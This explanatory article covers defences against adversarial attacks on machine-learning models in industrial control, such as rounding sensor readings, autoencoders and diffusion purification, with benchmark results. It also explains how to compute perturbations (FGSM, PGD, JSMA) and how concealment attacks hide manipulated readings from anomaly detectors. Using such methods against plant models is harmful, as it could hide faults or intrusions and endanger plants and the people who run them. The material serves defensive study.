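# Input-preprocessing defences against adversarial attacks on machine learning in industrial control

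## Learned models in industrial control and how their inputs can be manipulated

An industrial control system is the set of sensors, controllers, actuators and supervisory software that runs a physical process such as a chemical plant or a waterworks. Some of these systems now include models trained from data. A small, deliberately chosen change to such a model's input, called an adversarial perturbation, can make its output wrong. A preprocessing defence rounds, filters or otherwise alters sensor readings or camera images before they reach the model, to remove the perturbation's effect without changing the model. Most published evidence on these defences comes from fault diagnosis, attack detection and simulated visual control, and few studies have tested them directly on learned controllers in real plants.

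### The control loop and the models in it

The first stage of SWaT, a working water-treatment testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, shows how a control loop works. It has a tank with an inlet valve, two pumps that drain it, and sensors for the inflow and water level. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer wired to the equipment, reads the level, compares it with the permitted range and switches the valve and pumps accordingly. The water rises or falls, the sensor measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's actions change the process and therefore the measurements it receives next. The PLC also sends readings and actuator states to a supervisory system, usually abbreviated SCADA, which displays them to operators and stores them in databases.

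Learned models can run at almost any level of an industrial operation. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, gives examples ranging from small pre-trained models on PLCs, for tasks such as local anomaly detection, to models that predict maintenance needs for a whole site. Large language models appear mostly in the higher-level business networks.

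Direct control is the rarest use of learned models in industrial control. One example is a distillation column that purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Conventional automation had not managed to hold the column's liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa trained a controller on a simulator of the column by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward). Operators reviewed its recommendations for six months before it moved the valves itself. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the controller ran for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover, cut steam use by about 40% over the following year compared with manual control, and has been in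 routine production for more than four years. Yokogawa (2023) announced the formal adoption in March 2023. These are the companies' own figures, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage.

A larger installation is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several such controllers run the unit that strips acid gas from the feed. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports preliminary savings of 10–15% in steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gas) and about 5% in power. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the companies were still evaluating the system in detail in October 2025. At both sites, the existing interlocks, which act independently of the learned controller, stayed active.

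In a more cautious arrangement, the model proposes setpoints, the target values that ordinary control loops hold. Evonik Oxeno does this at its chemical sites in Marl and Antwerp with models built from more than a million pre-calculated simulations, and operators review the recommendations before changing anything. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam consumption in one distillation process fell by 6% on average after a dashboard based on the models was introduced in late 2024.

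Much more of the research concerns models that only observe. A fault diagnoser, for example, uses the readings to classify the process as normal or as having one of several known faults. The usual benchmark is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. *Quantum Computing Assisted Deep Learning for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) describes it as having 41 measured and 11 manipulated variables, 20 faults, and one sample every three minutes. Diagnosers for it can be small. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) combined pruning, clustering and quantisation to shrink a model by 91.5% while keeping accuracy above 94%. By 2025, CISA was describing lightweight models that run on some modern PLCs.

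An attack detector uses the same readings to look for signs of an intruder. One common design trains a network on normal operation to predict the next readings, subtracts the predictions from the actual readings, and raises an alarm when the accumulated differences pass a threshold. Another uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input through a narrow internal representation, and treats a large reconstruction error as suspicious. These detectors can perform poorly even without an adversary. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* (2026) reports that, in work at RWTH Aachen University, a detector based on a large language model raised alerts almost constantly on SWaT data. In the same work, disturbance on a wireless link made packet timings vary enough to trigger false alarms in detectors that rely on regular traffic.

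The effect of a false reading depends on the model's role. A false reading given to a controller moves a valve, and the effect carries forward through the control loop. One given to a fault diagnoser or a detector sends engineers after the wrong fault or stops an alarm from sounding, without directly changing the process.

### Computing a perturbation

The model f takes as input x, the list of readings at one moment. The attacker replaces x with x + δ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any one reading, so |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i. Plant readings come in different units, so researchers usually divide each by its standard deviation first. An ε of 0.1 then allows a change of a tenth of a standard deviation, or 5 mm for a tank level with a standard deviation of 50 mm.

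The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct answer, and J for the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ contains one slope gᵢ per reading, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that reading increases. For small changes, the total rise in loss is roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ. Within the budget, this sum is largest when every reading moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, which gives ε times the sum of all |gᵢ|. With 50 inputs, an average |gᵢ| of 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the loss rises by about 1, although no reading has moved by more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

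The straight-line approximation holds only close to x, so a better attack takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. This is projected gradient descent (PGD):

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y)), x − ε, x + ε)

The index k counts steps of the attack, α is the step size (smaller than ε), and the clip moves any reading outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Implementations often start from a random point inside the budget. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) treat FGSM as a fast but weak attack and the iterated version as much stronger. Testing a defence only against FGSM is therefore weak evidence that it works.

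Both formulas assume a correct answer y, which is available for a diagnoser but not for a controller. To attack a controller, the attacker chooses a different J, such as the distance between the manipulated and normal control actions, or the closeness of the action to some harmful value. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

Other attacks limit the number of readings changed. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) ranks inputs by their influence on the output and alters the most influential ones until the classification changes. This suits a plant, where an intruder may have full control of a few channels and none of the others.

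A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients, as the formulas above require. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks these but can use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model on similar data, computing the perturbation on the substitute and applying it to the target. This relies on both models making the same errors, which they often do. Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, used JSMA against attack detectors for a small-scale power system while treating the target model as unknown. Performance fell by 16 percentage points for a random forest and by 20 for a single decision tree, neither of which has gradients that an attacker could follow directly.

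Many black-box attacks in other fields query the target repeatedly and learn from its outputs, but in a plant each query could set off an alarm. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) therefore assumes an attacker who never queries the detector. This attacker eavesdrops on the traffic and trains an autoencoder to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones within milliseconds. The method worked against three detector architectures, and the researchers also ran their attacks in real time on a physical testbed. On WADI, a water-distribution dataset, manipulating 4 of 82 sensors cut a detector's recall, the share of attacks it catches, from 0.68 to 0.12.

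### Why sensor readings are unlike images

Most research on adversarial perturbations concerns images, and some of its practices are poorly suited to industrial control. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, while the industrial benchmarks Tennessee Eastman and SWaT have 52 and 51 variables. With fewer inputs, an attacker has fewer small changes to combine, but a defence also has less redundant information for repairing a corrupted value.

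Each value also has a physical unit, a possible range and a known measurement error. A reading that puts a valve at 140% open reveals the forgery, whereas a pixel can take any brightness without arousing suspicion. The readings are also physically related. In a straight-sided tank, the rise in level multiplied by the cross-section must equal inflow minus outflow over the same period, so an attacker who forges only the level creates a mismatch that anyone can check for. Erba and colleagues tested replay attacks, in which the intruder plays back recordings of normal operation, and found that these raised more alarms than before unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings. With less control, the replayed values disagreed with the untouched ones.

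The attacker must also make successive readings form a plausible history, producing each one before knowing the next. Zizzo and colleagues found that knowing how the process evolves was crucial for staying hidden. An attacker without this knowledge can only optimise one time step at a time.

An attacker can also benefit from time, because a biased sensor keeps affecting a control loop for as long as the bias lasts, whereas a perturbed photograph causes a single misclassification. Suppose a controller balances the inflow and outflow of a tank ten square metres in area, and the flow reading is off by 0.1 cubic metres per hour. The level drifts by one centimetre an hour, or 24 centimetres a day, even though the sensor error is small enough that it might pass for poor calibration.

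For these reasons, a single ε applied to all sensors is more a convention borrowed from image research than a description of any real intruder. Zizzo and colleagues make the same complaint about the standard distance measures. Results stated in terms of ε remain useful for comparing defences, but they are less informative about how a plant would fare.

### What access the attacker needs

To change a reading, an intruder has to write to the path it travels along, and the point on that path determines which model receives the false value. If the intruder writes between the sensor and the PLC, the PLC itself acts on the false value. In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) describe an intruder who raises the reported tank level without changing the true level, so the pump keeps running until the tank is empty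 and may burn out. If the intruder writes between the PLC and SCADA, the PLC still works with true values, but operators and detectors receive false ones. A learned controller that runs as a supervisory program above the PLC is exposed to attacks at both points.

Erba and colleagues list several ways an attacker can gain access, including attaching a device to the plant network, intercepting traffic to a remote substation and taking over a PLC. Many older field devices support neither authentication nor encryption, so they do little to stop an intruder who has gained access. After the attack of 29 December 2025 on Polish energy sites, investigators traced the intruder's activity to a PLC with a built-in cellular modem, which CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes as an unusual starting point.

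Zizzo and colleagues tested the concealment scenario in 2019 on recorded SWaT data. The recording contained a real attack meant to overflow the first tank, and their detector caught it. They then simulated an intruder who had full knowledge of the detector and the process and could adjust the actuator readings sent to the detector. These adjustments brought the accumulated error below the alarm threshold for both sensors. When the manipulation ended, the readings jumped back to their true values and the error spiked. The later demonstration by Erba and colleagues needed neither knowledge of the detector nor a recording.

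An attacker who can set a tank's level reading to any value can make the tank overflow without computing a gradient. A small, optimised perturbation is worth the effort only if the attacker has to stay hidden, can reach only a few channels, or would trigger simple range checks with a cruder change. These conditions are realistic for a patient, well-funded attacker, but they do not describe most recorded intrusions.

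### What attackers have been doing

Attackers in 2026 seem mostly to have used cruder methods. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, which draws on Kaspersky's review of the second quarter, argues that an attacker's knowledge of the process determines whether an attack is a nuisance or a disaster. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration forced two sets of valves open, flooding the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroying them. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, deleted itself because of a coding error, and its developers had never finished the function meant to raise chlorine levels.

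Some attackers falsify readings crudely. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity* (2026) describes how intruders breached tank gauges at US petrol stations and changed the fuel levels on the operators' displays. The gauges were reachable online without a password. Officials reported no physical damage.

The argument that attackers need extensive process knowledge has a counterexample from October 2026, when attackers reached refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French supermarkets. Báo Mới, a Vietnamese news site, reports that they stretched the defrost cycle from one hour to eight, and that the head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI blamed weak passwords and devices connected directly to the internet. China's security ministry, quoted in Global Times' *French supermarket cyberattacks highlights physical risks of hacking*, said the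 attackers had exploited software flaws to bypass authentication, which conflicts with ANSSI's account. In both accounts, the attackers caused the damage by changing one setting that any shop manager understands, which takes far less process knowledge than attacking a refinery.

The barrier to attacking industrial control systems is also falling. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that the security company Dragos has observed several groups mapping control loops inside the networks they enter. The article also gives another vendor's count of 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, but US agencies describe similar behaviour. Their joint advisory of August 2026, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, warns that intruders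 use AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers and read out the controllers' contents to learn how a site works. These intruders use AI as a tool but do not target the plant's own models.

None of these accounts involves an adversarial perturbation of a learned model, and no field case appears to have been documented. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, since a successful concealment attack would look like a faulty sensor or go unnoticed. Still, few plants have given a learned model direct control, and intruders have had easier options. For most operators, passwords and network separation come first. Defences against adversarial perturbations make sense as preparation for a capable intruder who has already got past those measures.

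### The preprocessing defence

A preprocessing defence applies a transformation T to the input before it reaches the model, so the output is f(T(x)) instead of f(x). T should map x and x + δ to nearly the same value whenever δ lies within the budget, while preserving the information f needs to give the right answer. Researchers measure how well T preserves this information by clean accuracy, the accuracy on unmanipulated inputs. They measure overall success by robust accuracy, the accuracy under a stated attack and budget.

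The two requirements conflict more sharply in a plant than with photographs, because an early fault is also a small change in a few readings. A preprocessing step T that erases every change smaller than ε will also erase the first signs of a leaking valve if they are that small.

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Approaches for Enhancing Security and Resilience in Smart Control*, Zhang (2024) lists adding noise and compressing images as typical transformations and as effective against two standard attacks. But the survey's attacks come from Atari games and path planning, so it offers little guidance on sensor data.

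Preprocessing appeals to plants mostly for practical reasons. ENEOS spent six months checking its controller's recommendations before letting it act, and a retrained network would be a different controller that would arguably need the same checks. Preprocessing leaves the validated model's parameters unchanged. Anthi and colleagues point out that industrial devices have limited resources and that many are too old for modern security measures. Rounding a reading or averaging the last few takes almost no computation, so even these devices can do it. T also needs no gradients from f, so it can be placed in front of a random forest or a vendor's model whose internals the plant has never seen. Such a defence is model-agnostic, although some transformations work better if the model is retrained on their output.

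Engineers still need to test the system when the model f is frozen, because the plant now runs f together with the preprocessing step T, and f receives inputs that differ, at least slightly, from those on which they approved it.

The usual alternative is adversarial training, which changes the model itself. Training minimises a mixture of two losses:

α · J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · J(θ, x′, y)

In this formula, α is a weight, often 0.5, and x′ is a manipulated copy of x, produced by FGSM in the original method and by an iterated attack in stronger versions. The model learns to give the right answer on both. This addresses the weakness in the model itself, but it requires the training data, the right to modify the model, extra computation for every manipulated copy, and revalidation afterwards.

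There is evidence for adversarial training on industrial data, but some of it is weaker than it looks. In the 2020 experiments of Anthi and colleagues, both power-system detectors improved once the training data included manipulated samples. In 2025, Mustafa and colleagues generated 112,480 manipulated samples from SWaT's attack recordings, added them to recordings of normal operation, and trained detectors that reached 95% accuracy on the attack recordings. But 88% of the entries in those recordings are normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 88%. The manipulated training samples were also altered copies of entries from the recordings used for testing, which makes the test easier than an unfamiliar attack would be.

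Preprocessing is also vulnerable to an intruder who knows T and attacks f(T(x)) as a whole, which is called an adaptive attack. Some transformations only appear to resist such attacks because they hide the gradient from the attacker's calculation, an effect known as gradient masking. Rounding is the clearest example. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient gives FGSM no direction in which to change the input, even when a slightly larger change would move a reading to the next rounded value.

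## Rounding sensor readings and reconstructing them with an autoencoder

Rounding, or quantisation, replaces each reading with the nearest value on a fixed grid. An autoencoder replaces the whole list of readings with a similar list that fits the patterns in its training data. Both methods shrink the set of inputs that can reach the model. As a result, many slightly different lists of readings become identical or nearly identical.

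Quantisation here means rounding the model's inputs. The 2021 study that compressed a fault-diagnosis model for the Tennessee Eastman process used the same word for rounding numbers inside the model, which has no defensive purpose.

### Origins in image recognition

Researchers first proposed both methods as defences for image classifiers. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argued that images carry more detail than a classifier needs and that the surplus gives an attacker room to work. Their simplest remedy was to reduce the number of brightness levels. For a pixel value v between 0 and 1, keeping i bits means computing

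v′ = round(v · (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1)

With i = 1, every pixel becomes black or white. With i = 4, it takes one of 16 values.

The classifier stayed unchanged. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one-bit rounding lowered clean accuracy only from 99.43% to 99.33%. Most pixels in these images are already close to black or white, and a change of 0.30 cannot move a pixel from below 0.20 past the cutoff at 0.5. Rounding worked less well on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where four-bit rounding lowered clean accuracy from 94.84% to 93.11%. It raised accuracy from 0% to 84% under one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, but only from 15% to 21% under FGSM. Xu and colleagues did not consider rounding a good enough defence on its own and used it mainly to detect attacks.

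Rounding also does little against a large change to a few inputs. On MNIST, accuracy stayed at 0% even with rounding under a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that alters as few pixels as possible. The equivalent attack in a plant would come from an intruder who controls one or two sensors. A forged reading that is wrong by two standard deviations is still wrong by about two after rounding.

In these tests, the attacker did not know about the rounding. Xu and colleagues described how an informed attacker could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, making an image that looks uniformly grey to a person but rounds to any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) then tested informed attacks on MNIST and found a successful one for every original image, even with one-bit rounding. The attacker did have to change the images more, with the average Euclidean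 distance between the original and altered images rising from 1.38 without rounding to 3.86 with it.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, compared three-bit rounding with four other transformations on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. One of these, image quilting, cuts the image into five-by-five-pixel patches and replaces each with the most similar patch from a database of a million unmanipulated ones. Like rounding, quilting maps the input onto a smaller set, but one made of fragments of real data. With the network unchanged and the attacker unaware of the defence, the network classified 30–40% of manipulated images correctly after quilting. Its accuracy on clean images was 76%. Guo and colleagues found quilting more effective when they also trained the network on quilted images.

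### How a small push survives rounding

The following calculation does not come from any of the cited papers. It assumes that readings are in standard deviations and that the grid divides the range from −4 to +4 into 32 cells. Each cell is then 0.25 wide, and T replaces every reading in a cell with the cell's midpoint.

For a tank level with a standard deviation of 50 mm, a cell is 12.5 mm wide. Suppose an attacker raises the level reading by 0.03 standard deviations, or 1.5 mm. If the true reading is 5 mm above the bottom of its cell, the altered reading stays in that cell and rounding removes the change. If the true reading is 12 mm above the bottom, the altered reading crosses into the next cell, and the value that reaches the model jumps by 12.5 mm.

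In general, let Δ be the cell width, s the push (smaller than Δ), and u the distance from the bottom of the cell to the true reading. The reading crosses if u + s is at least Δ. If readings are spread evenly within their cells, this happens to a fraction s/Δ of them, and each one that crosses moves by Δ. The average shift is therefore

(s/Δ) · Δ = s

With s = 0.03 and Δ = 0.25, 12% of readings move by 0.25 and the rest do not move. The average shift is still 0.03, the same as without rounding.

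This matters for any model that adds up many readings. In the earlier FGSM example, 50 inputs with an average slope of 0.2 and a budget of 0.1 raised the loss by about 1. With rounding, about 20 of the inputs (40%) cross into the next cell. Each adds 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 to the loss, so the total increase is again about 1.

Rounding adds scatter. The shift of a single reading has a standard deviation of √(s(Δ − s)), which is about 0.08 here, or almost three times the push itself, so the effect of an attack on one reading is unpredictable. But when a model sums N equally weighted readings, the total push grows in proportion to N and the scatter only in proportion to √N. The scatter is 38% of the total push for 52 readings and 7% for 1,664 readings (52 sensors over 32 time steps).

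The last figure assumes that each reading's position in its cell is independent of the others. A slow-moving level may stay in the same cell for a whole window, in which case either all of its values cross a cell boundary together or none do. The scatter is then larger, so rounding is more likely to stop the attack. Neural networks also do more than add up their inputs, so the calculation can explain a tendency but cannot predict accuracy.

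It does help explain the image results. In the CIFAR-10 tests, FGSM changed pixels by up to 0.016, and neighbouring values on the 16-level grid were 0.067 apart. If pixel values were spread evenly, about 24% of them crossed a rounding boundary, and rounding left the average push unchanged. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops soon after it finds a wrong answer, so a small disturbance is likely to undo it. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of detection methods, warns that a badly built squeezer can enlarge the perturbation. In the tank example, 12% of readings cross a rounding boundary, and for those a push of 0.03 becomes 0.25, about eight times as large.

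Rounding affects an early fault the same way it affects an attack. If a slow leak shifts a level by 0.03 standard deviations, the shift also survives rounding on average, and a model that sums over time can still detect it.

The grid's position also matters. With 32 cells between −4 and +4, every sensor's mean falls on a cell boundary, so ordinary noise flips a steady reading near the mean between two values. In a feedback loop, those flips could reach the valves. Moving the grid by half a cell puts the mean at a midpoint, where a perturbation of up to 0.125 doesn't change the rounded value of a reading at the mean. Readings beyond ±4 need a separate rule, because if T places them all in the end cells, a severe fault looks the same as a moderate one.

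### Reconstruction with an autoencoder

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses the readings x into a shorter list of numbers, and a decoder, which expands that list into a full set of readings AE(x). Training usually minimises the average of ‖x − AE(x)‖², the squared difference between the readings and their reconstruction. The list is too short to store every input exactly, so the network has to use regularities, such as a tank level that rises whenever inflow exceeds outflow. Forged values that break these regularities are hard to store, so the reconstruction tends to leave them out.

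In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) used an autoencoder to protect image classifiers. They trained the autoencoder only on unmanipulated images and placed it in front of an already trained classifier, without retraining the classifier. They reasoned that natural images occupy a thin, curved surface in the space of possible images, and that manipulated images lie slightly off it. The autoencoder moves nearby images back towards the surface, and separate detectors reject images that are too far from it to repair.

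On CIFAR-10, MagNet lowered clean accuracy from 90.6% to 86.8%. Against ten attacks computed without knowledge of the defence, it rejected or correctly classified 76% to 100% of the manipulated images. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, it was weakest when the changes were medium-sized, too large for the autoencoder to repair reliably but too small for the detectors to catch. When Meng and Chen ran the same attack on the autoencoder and classifier together, accuracy fell to about zero. Choosing one of eight autoencoders at random raised it to just over 80%, if the attacker had prepared for only one of them.

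Another weakness of MagNet involves L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all changes to the input and tend to concentrate the change in fewer pixels. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) examined these attacks, and *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) summarises its finding that MagNet was less effective against them than against attacks that limit Euclidean distance, even when the attacker was unaware of MagNet. This matters in plants because an intruder there is more likely to control a few channels than all of them.

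Suppose two level sensors on the same tank normally agree, and the autoencoder has learned only this relationship. If an intruder raises one reading by 10 cm, the closest pair of matching readings has both 5 cm too high. The reconstruction therefore halves the error in the forged reading but adds a 5 cm error to the correct one. With five sensors that normally agree, each reconstructed reading would be only 2 cm too high. Reconstruction depends on this redundancy, and many plant variables have little of it.

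The same geometry gives a rough idea of how much of a perturbation a reconstruction can remove. A purely linear autoencoder maps n readings to the nearest point on a flat surface of k dimensions, so a perturbation in a random direction keeps, on average, a fraction k/n of its squared length. With 52 readings and k = 10, it keeps 19% of its squared length, or 44% of its length. But a perturbation that lies within the surface passes through unchanged. In a tank, an attacker could produce one by forging the level together with flows that account for it. This requires control of several channels and some knowledge of how they move together.

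The autoencoder's training data determine what else it removes. Meng and Chen used "normal" to mean unmanipulated, while plant engineers usually mean fault-free. An autoencoder trained only on fault-free operation will pull a faulty plant's readings towards healthy ones and hide the fault from the diagnoser behind it. Erba and colleagues' concealment attack relied on the same effect. An autoencoder in front of a fault diagnoser must therefore also be trained on known faults, and it may still distort a fault missing from its training data.

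### Diffusion models and plant hardware

Later defences used an approach called adversarial purification, which replaced the autoencoder with generative models that can produce new, realistic examples. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, describe several stages in its development. Defense-GAN searches for the generated image closest to the input and passes that to the classifier. DiffPure uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data step by step.

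Diffusion purification first adds noise to the input:

xₜ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

Here z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the process adds more noise. With α = 0.8, for example, a perturbation of 0.03 shrinks to 0.027, while the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.45, much larger than the perturbation. The model then removes the noise in small steps, each moving the input towards data that resemble its training set. Training uses neither the classifier nor any attacks, so the defence does not depend on one type of attack.

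Amerehi and Healy tested purification on ImageNet photographs with three classifiers. It restored much of the accuracy lost to attacks on pixel values and frequency content, but accuracy on clean images fell by 5.6% to 8.6%, depending on the classifier. They point out that earlier studies usually left out this loss, even though a system in use cannot distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones and has to purify them all.

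Computation is the obvious obstacle to using the diffusion model in a plant. An autoencoder needs one pass through a small network, and the one in Erba and colleagues' attack finished within milliseconds. With Amerehi and Healy's settings, the diffusion model takes about 150 denoising steps for each image. If a control loop runs ten times a second, each step must finish in less than a millisecond, which is probably too fast for a PLC, since PLCs run small models at best.

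An ordinary server could plausibly run diffusion purification fast enough for slow monitoring. The Tennessee Eastman process supplies one sample every three minutes, which leaves 1.2 seconds for each diffusion step, and a window of 1,664 sensor values is less than a hundredth of the size of the 256-by-256 colour images for which the diffusion model was built. It is unknown whether purification would help, because these results concern photographs, and the noise that hides a perturbation also hides the first signs of a fault. The output also varies from run to run because the noise is random, so engineers would have to approve a range of outputs for each input. For now, diffusion purification is a candidate for diagnosis on a server but is poorly suited to control hardware.

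### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) tested rounding and autoencoders on industrial data from the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. Their models diagnose faults but do not control anything.

The data came from an extended version of the simulation with 28 fault types and 100 runs of each. Every run records 52 sensor values at 2,000 time steps. The models receive a sliding window of 32 time steps, which covers 96 minutes at the process's usual sampling rate.

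The benchmark covers three networks. The largest, a multilayer perceptron with about 3.5 million parameters, treats the window as one long list of numbers. A recurrent network of gated units, with about 205,000 parameters, processes the window step by step. A temporal convolutional network (TCN), with about 152,000 parameters, slides learned filters along the time axis. Without any defence or attack, all three had an accuracy of about 0.9.

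Pozdnyakov and colleagues ran six attacks with budgets of up to 0.3 standard deviations: random noise, FGSM, a transfer version of FGSM, PGD, DeepFool (which looks for the nearest decision boundary) and Carlini–Wagner. They compared five defences: rounding, the autoencoder, adversarial training, gradient regularisation (which penalises steep slopes during training) and defensive distillation (which trains a second network on the softened outputs of the first). They tuned each defence on the TCN, because it ran fastest, and then used the same settings on the other two networks.

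The main setting for rounding is the number of levels. The table gives the TCN's clean accuracy after retraining on rounded data. Pozdnyakov and colleagues do not state the range of their grid, so the middle columns are again based on an assumed range of ±4 standard deviations. The typical rounding error is Δ/√12, which is derived by treating readings as evenly spread within each cell and is only approximate for the coarsest grids.

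| Levels | Grid step (standard deviations) | Typical rounding error | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | – | – | 0.90 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0.072 | 0.82 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.036 | 0.86 |
| 128 | 0.063 | 0.018 | 0.87 |
| 256 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.90 |

Accuracy is still 0.76 when sensor readings are rounded to only four levels, so most diagnoses must depend on large, sustained movements in the readings. The remaining accuracy seems to depend on fine detail, since increasing the number of levels from 32 to 256 adds up to 8 percentage points. Pozdnyakov and colleagues chose 32 levels as a compromise between accuracy and protection.

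The autoencoder reduced clean accuracy more than rounding did. It was a simple model with linear layers, trained to recover readings from slightly noisy copies. Clean accuracy fell to 0.77 even after the TCN was retrained on the autoencoder's output.

The next table shows the TCN's accuracy under FGSM. The last two rows involve adversarial training, either alone or combined with rounding.

| Defence | Clean | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.30 |
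|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 32 levels | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Autoencoder | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 256 levels with adversarial training | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Without a defence, a push of 0.03 standard deviations, or 1.5 mm on the example tank, halves the number of correct diagnoses. Rounding to 32 levels prevents most of that loss, but its benefit fades quickly as the push grows, and at 0.30 the rounded model does slightly worse than the undefended one. These results partly fit the cell arithmetic for the assumed grid, where 12% of readings cross into another cell at a push of 0.03, 24% cross at 0.06, and every reading crosses at least once at 0.30.

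The arithmetic does not explain why rounding helps so much at 0.03, where the average perturbation should be large enough to survive it. Retraining may be one reason, since a model trained on rounded readings cannot learn to depend on fine differences. Rounding may also disrupt the attack's gradient calculation. The 32-level model resisted DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner much better than the simpler FGSM, which is a possible sign of gradient masking.

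Whether rounding helps also depends on the network. With the multilayer perceptron, rounding was harmful at attack budgets of 0.12 and above. At a budget of 0.30, the network scored 0.19 with rounding and 0.46 without it. With the recurrent network, rounding still helped at that budget, raising the score from 0.30 to 0.39. Reusing the TCN's 32-level setting on another model could therefore leave a plant worse off under a strong attack than if it had not rounded at all.

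Unlike rounding, the autoencoder lowers accuracy by 13 points even on clean data, but accuracy then falls little further until the attack budget becomes large. The two defences are nearly level at a budget of 0.03, and the autoencoder is 15 points ahead at 0.06. Pozdnyakov and colleagues regard it as promising across attack types and suggest trying better architectures, but they add that the autoencoder's own vulnerability still needs to be studied. MagNet's failure against an informed attacker suggests that this is the main open question.

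Both defences lower accuracy when there is no attack, so whether they are worth using depends on how often attacks happen. At a budget of 0.06, the autoencoder gains 30 points under attack and loses 13 otherwise, so it raises average accuracy only if more than about 30% of windows are under attack. For 32-level rounding, the threshold is about 35% at the same budget and 22% at a budget of 0.03. No plant is under attack that often. Average accuracy is a poor guide to harm, because an intruder chooses the moment when a wrong diagnosis does the most damage. Still, a defence that misdiagnoses an extra one in eight ordinary windows would be hard to justify to the people who run the plant.

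All of this comes from a single simulated process, but work on images suggests the same. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that individual defences tend to work against particular attacks and that no single mechanism handles all of them.

### Retraining and the claim to be model-agnostic

Rounding and autoencoders are both model-agnostic in principle, but Pozdnyakov and colleagues state that in the benchmark the diagnoser must be retrained on rounded data. They tested the autoencoder with both the original TCN and a retrained one. The retrained TCN had higher clean accuracy (0.77 versus 0.75) and was more robust.

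The results with random noise suggest why rounding needs retraining. Noise of 0.03 standard deviations on every reading lowered the undefended TCN's accuracy to 0.83, and noise of 0.06 lowered it to 0.55. Under the assumed range, rounding to 32 levels introduces a typical error of 0.072. The comparison is loose because rounding errors differ from random noise, but without retraining, the TCN's accuracy might well fall to between 0.5 and 0.6 even when there is no attack. With 256 levels, the typical error is only 0.009, and the original model would probably cope. However, the levels are then only about 0.03 apart, and an attacker who shifts readings by that much moves nearly all of them to the next level, so rounding that is fine enough to work without retraining appears too fine to protect the model.

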